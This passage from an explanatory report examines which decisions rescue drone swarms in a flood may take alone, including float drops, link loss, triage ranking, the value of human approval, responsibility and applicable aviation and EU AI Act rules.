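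Setting limits before launch is a form of oversight that Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich call anticipatory. They distinguish it from live supervision and from reviewing the system's actions periodically or afterwards. They argue that live supervision suits decentralised swarms badly, which leaves the other two. They class all three as being on the loop, but this report counts a swarm as acting alone when it works within preset limits and nobody is expected to step in. They also hold that missions such as rescue should ideally have live supervision. A review afterwards comes too late to help a person awaiting rescue, so the preset limits have to be good.

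### Applying the tests in the flooded town

Suppose the team has tested its drones by day, in dry weather and moderate wind. The first four tests might then come out like this:

| Action | Evidence from these conditions? | Can someone undo or contain an error? | Does asking cost more than it gains? | Can the drones detect unfamiliar conditions? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replan a route | Yes | Yes, for some battery | Yes | Mostly, from wind, battery and position quality | Acts alone |
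| Descend to look | Down to 30 metres | Yes, unless the drone hits something | Down to 30 metres | Not near thin cables | Acts alone to 30 metres, asks below that |
| Drop a float | Only with dummies in calm water | No | Sometimes | Not the current, or what the person is holding on to | Asks |
| Declare an area clear | No | Not once boats have skipped it | No | No | Asks |
| Rank people for rescue | No | Only until a boat leaves | No | No | A person ranks them |

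The float is the most difficult row because both dropping it and drowning are irreversible. Suppose that of 100 sightings of somebody in the water, 60 are real and 40 are floating debris. A float dropped at once helps 30% of the people, and one dropped a minute later, after the operator has looked, helps 20%. A swarm that acts alone then helps 18 people and wastes 40 floats. If it asks first, it helps 12 people and wastes no floats, provided the operator always judges correctly. With plenty of floats, the main effect of requiring approval is that six fewer people are helped.

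But suppose the team has only 20 floats. Drones acting alone would use them up on the first 20 sightings, of which about 12 are real, and help 3.6 people on average. If the operator approves each drop, all 20 floats go to real people and help 4. So whether the drones should act alone can depend on how many floats the team has. The percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out the risk that a float hits someone or that someone lets go of a tree to reach one. The operator should approve each drop until the team has tested drops in moving water.

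Declaring an area clear fails nearly every test, so the drones should go no further than marking a street "searched once".

### What ends a permission

Each permission needs conditions that end it, and the drones need to know what to do next:

| Permission | What ends it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Replan a route | Wind close to the limit, a poor satellite position, or a near miss between drones | The drones fly home at their assigned heights |
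| Descend to 30 metres | Dusk, a helicopter in the area, or contact with any object | The drones climb to their agreed height |
| Drop a float once approved | A boat within reach, several people close together, or an earlier drop that missed badly | The drone stays and keeps filming |
| Mark a street "searched once" | The camera fails its check at the heated panel, or someone turns up in a marked street | The drone's marks since its last good check go back to "unsearched" |
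| Show readings that help a person rank casualties | A reading fails or conflicts with another | The screen shows "unknown", never a low priority |

The fourth row applies to streets the drone has already marked. A camera that fails its check at 15:00 may have fogged up at any point since its last successful check, so every street marked after that earlier check is in doubt.

A team can also set two thresholds for one measure. Besides their 10% limit on cloakroom robots standing still, Abeywickrama and colleagues list a looser limit of 20%, apparently for the worst case. A rescue team could have the software alert the operator at the lower limit and withdraw the swarm's permission to act alone at the higher one.

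Drones may narrow their own permissions, but only a person should widen them again, after finding out what went wrong. Permissions also have to narrow when no message gets through. If the operator withdraws a permission at 14:10, a drone that lost contact at 14:08 won't receive the message. Permissions should therefore expire unless the operator's station keeps renewing them.

### When the link is lost

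A drone that has lost its link can't ask about anything, so every decision assigned to the operator needs an answer in advance.

The drone can return, wait, continue or, if it belongs to a group, send one of the others as a messenger:

| Response | Advantage | Drawback | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The team gets the drone and its pictures back | Flying 2 kilometres takes over 4 minutes, and the streets go unsearched | A low battery, or a fault in the drone |
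| Wait | The drone keeps its place if the link comes back | It uses battery without searching | Outages that usually end within a minute |
| Continue | The search goes on where radio is poor | Sightings get out late, and new orders don't get in | Filming streets in airspace closed to others |
| Send a messenger | Sightings get out and orders get in | One drone stops searching during each trip | Groups of several drones |

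Robots that search underground have had to work out of contact with their operators for years. DARPA's Subterranean Challenge held its final in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky. Each team's robots had an hour to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and heated dummies, with one person supervising them. A find counted only if the report got out of the mine, so teams placed radio relays inside, and robots that went beyond them had to come back into range to report. Two teams tied on 23 objects, and CERBERUS won the $2 million prize on a tie-break. Robots can therefore do useful work out of contact, but even the best teams missed 17 objects, and their robots didn't have to deal with surprises like a helicopter arriving mid-search.

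Suppose four drones in the flooded town are searching behind tower blocks, 400 metres beyond radio range. A drone acting as messenger needs 50 seconds to get back into range at 8 metres per second, and 100 seconds for the round trip. If one leaves every 5 minutes, a sighting waits 2.5 minutes on average for the next departure and reaches the operator after about 3 minutes 20 seconds. The trips take up a third of one drone's time, or 8% of the group's. If a messenger leaves as soon as any drone sees a person, the operator hears within a minute. The routine trips are still worth keeping, because without them an operator who hears nothing can't tell whether the drones have found nobody or have crashed.

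In a reasonable sequence, a drone that loses its link first climbs to its maximum agreed height, where it might have a clear line to the car park, and waits there for up to a minute. If the link stays down, the drone goes back to its streets but is no longer allowed to descend for a closer look. Its group sends messengers as above, and each one brings back renewed permissions and any new no-fly zones. A group that has had no renewal for 10 minutes flies home.

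The expiry time also affects other aircraft. If a group of drones 2 kilometres away loses contact just before the operator closes a block of airspace, the drones could search for another 10 minutes and then take 4 minutes to fly back. Unless every drone has confirmed the order, the air coordinator should assume that the block may not be empty for 14 minutes, which is too long for a helicopter with an injured person to wait. Where a helicopter might have to land, the team could set the expiry time at 3 minutes and accept that the drones will fly home more often.

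Losing the link also affects whether a drone should drop its float without approval. A cut-off drone that finds someone in the water would have to wait at least 100 seconds for approval by messenger, plus the time the operator needs to look. If drops in moving water have gone well in tests, it seems better to let the drone use its float than to have it wait while the person drifts away. The team should decide this before launch and write it down.

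### Finding casualties and ranking them

The Triage Challenge ended with finals in Texas in November 2026. In one simulated disaster, a tornado had hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties, some in collapsed buildings and basements, some slumped in cars, and some walking around asking for help (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). The University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

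The finals had two parts. In the first, robots had to find casualties, assess them quickly, identify their injuries and measure their vital signs. Only teams that passed these tests at full autonomy could enter the second part, in which the robots worked with medics. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the weights for that second score:

| Measure | Weight |
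|---|---|
| Severely injured people whom medics treated in time | 20% |
| Fast, accurate location by the robots | 25% |
| Fast, accurate first assessment by the robots | 25% |
| Correct evacuation priorities | 15% |
| Right people picked for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

DART won three of the four prize-carrying component tests, in which the robots worked on their own, but RoboScout won DARPA's grand prize for working with medics. This is a good reason for a rescue service to test robots and medics together.

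The scoring also rewarded autonomy for its own sake, giving teams 15 extra points if their robots ran autonomously at least 60% of the time. If each measure in the table runs from 0 to 100, that bonus is worth as much as raising the share of severely injured people treated in time from 25% to 100%. DARPA describes the prize as going to the team that saved the most lives, but a team could earn the bonus without saving more people. The result is good evidence that robots can help medics find and assess people in a staged disaster, but weak evidence that robots should decide who gets help first.

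One obstacle is that drones can't yet measure vital signs reliably from a distance. Longo cites a study in which drones estimated heart rate with an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and got no usable result in a third of the recordings. Movement, poor light, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected performance. If a protocol treated a pulse above 120 as urgent, an error of that size could put someone with a pulse of 110 in the wrong group. The missing readings are more worrying, because badly hurt people often have blood and dirt on them. Software that moved people without a reading down the list would tend to leave the worst injured until last. Longo also points out that studies of remote triage have relied heavily on healthy volunteers and simulated injuries, so real casualties may be harder to measure.

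A ranking also depends on what the rescuers are trying to achieve, which better sensors cannot determine. Suppose one boat can reach either four people on a roof or one person clinging to a tree, and will save whoever it reaches. Without the boat, each person on the roof has a 90% chance of surviving and the person in the tree has a 30% chance. Going to the roof saves 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 lives on average, and going to the tree saves 0.7. If the chance on the roof is instead 80%, going there saves 0.8 lives on average and ranks first. No drone can estimate survival to within ten percentage points from a thermal image. A commander might also reasonably prioritize a child, or refuse to send a crew into the current around the tree.

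Longo adds that once the system ranks people for rescue, those the drones never saw can be left out of consideration. In the flooded town, the family in the attic would be missing from the list. The screen should therefore show unsearched buildings alongside the people found, and the incident commander should weigh both.

### Whether human approval protects anyone

A rescue service could respond to all this by requiring a person to approve every serious decision, and there are good reasons to do so. The operator may know that a boat is already on its way, or that the people on this street are deaf and won't respond to a loudspeaker. In the simulations with a language model described earlier, far more missions succeeded when operators reviewed the plans and could add what they knew. People who lose a relative are also owed an explanation from someone who had the authority to choose differently.

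The argument against requiring human approval is that it does not improve decisions. In the earlier example, an operator who reviewed 100 recommendations made the same number of correct decisions as someone who accepted them all. Longo reviews research suggesting that requiring a human in the loop can encourage "rubber-stamping" and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. The person nearest the system then becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that many people caused, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

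Which of these descriptions fits often depends on the time available. If the town has 300 streets and checking one properly takes 2 minutes, one operator needs 10 hours to check them all. A plan that allows 100 minutes leaves 20 seconds per street, which is enough to glance at a picture and press a button. Whoever wrote that plan has chosen rubber-stamping, even if the procedure calls it something else. The team could add reviewers, or leave most streets at "searched once" and fully check only those that boats would otherwise visit next.

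Longo cites four conditions for effective oversight: the supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The operator in the car park therefore needs a stop command that reaches the drones, pictures that show which areas the camera could not see, enough rest to think clearly, and the intention to find errors rather than clear the queue. An approval step that lacks one of these may still look fine in the log, but exercises with planted errors can reveal the problem.

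The two cases come out differently for different decisions:

- **Replanning a route.** Approval adds almost nothing, because the operator has no better information and the drones would wait for every turn.
- **Dropping a float.** Approval is real, since a person can often tell a swimmer from a log, but it costs time that the swimmer may not have.
- **Declaring an area clear.** Approval is worth having only if the operator has the time and information to refuse. The answer is to repair the step, because without it nobody would bring in what the boat crews know.
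- **Ranking people.** A finished list invites a quick yes. The commander should see the observations first and set the order, and could then compare it with the software's suggestion.

The last point has some support. Longo cites triage experiments in which people stayed more engaged and followed ethical rules more closely when software advised them or handled delegated tasks than when they left triage to the software.

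Longo's own position is close to a middle course, based on the idea of meaningful human control. This has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to people's reasons for the mission ("tracking"), and at least one responsible person or institution must understand what the system can do and what may follow from it ("tracing"). Neither condition requires a person to direct every drone. On this view, a swarm can search, map and detect hazards alone, while people decide on rescue priorities, risks to responders, privacy and exceptional cases.

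The drones in the flooded town could fail the tracking test even with an operator watching throughout. If they keep covering streets efficiently after the care home calls, they are following their rules but no longer serving the purpose of the search. Having the operator approve each new street would not help if there were no way to enter the call on the screen.

### Who answers for the result

The fifth test is easy to pass on paper, because a team can write the operator's name next to every action. Longo argues that responsibility should match what people are actually able and authorised to do. For the flooded town, that suggests a division such as this:

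- The **supplier** answers for the stated limits of the drones and for a display that shows uncertainty honestly.
- The **head of the rescue service** answers for the list of permissions, the training and the number of staff.
- The **incident commander** answers for rescue priorities and for the risks that crews take.
- The **operator** answers for decisions that they had the time and information to make.

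The Melbourne drone show is a useful check on such a list. If investigators had looked only at the pilot's decision to launch, three other problems would have remained for the next show: the pressure to go ahead, the wind display that the pilot didn't know about, and the missing alert.

Logs can also shift blame onto the operator. If the log records only that the operator approved "clear" at 14:32, it is evidence against the operator and nobody else. It should also record which images were on the screen, how good the view was, how many requests were waiting, and any reason the operator gave. An inquiry can then tell whether the operator was overloaded, broke the rules, or faced a case where reasonable people would disagree about what the rules should be. Longo takes this three-way distinction from the philosopher Maureen Sie. Overload calls for more staff or fewer alerts, while disagreement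 calls for a discussion of the permission.

Longo also wants the people affected to be able to challenge a decision. In a flood, a phone number could be enough. If a resident calls to say that a neighbour is still inside, the street should go back to "unsearched" immediately, without anyone first having to prove the drones wrong.

Keeping people in charge can also be hard on them. Operators may watch someone on a roof in close-up for an hour without being able to help. Longo describes research on remote drone operators that found physical distance does not reliably protect them from guilt or distress, even when they have broken no rule. A service that keeps these decisions with people should plan breaks and support for its operators afterwards.

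### Aviation and AI law

A flight that passes the five tests may still be illegal. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's standard rules for small drones, known as Part 107, bar one person from flying more than one drone at a time and require the drone to stay within sight. The agency can waive both limits. Public bodies can also fly under a separate authorisation, and the agency has a fast-track process for emergencies. In August 2025 it proposed a set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond sight. A US team should check which rules are in force before planning its flights.

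European drone rules (Regulation 2019/947) generally require an authorisation based on a risk assessment for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and normally also for one pilot flying 20 drones. However, the EU's basic aviation law (Regulation 2018/1139) excludes search and rescue and firefighting carried out by or for a public authority under a member state's responsibility. A fire service may therefore come under national rules, while a volunteer group flying the same drones on its own initiative comes under the European ones. Both need to settle which rules apply with their aviation authority long before a flood.

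The EU's AI Act regulates what the software is used for rather than how it flies. Longo notes that the Act classes AI for emergency dispatch and for triage of emergency patients as high-risk and requires human oversight. At least on paper, this oversight goes well beyond recording a name in a log. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to, among other things, understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

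These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for this group of uses, so a team needs to confirm which date now applies. It also needs to check how its software uses the pictures. Drones that only film streets may well fall outside the high-risk group, but a program that uses the same pictures to rank rescues for the boats probably falls inside it. Adding that ranking to the operator's screen could therefore change the team's legal duties, even if the drones fly as before.
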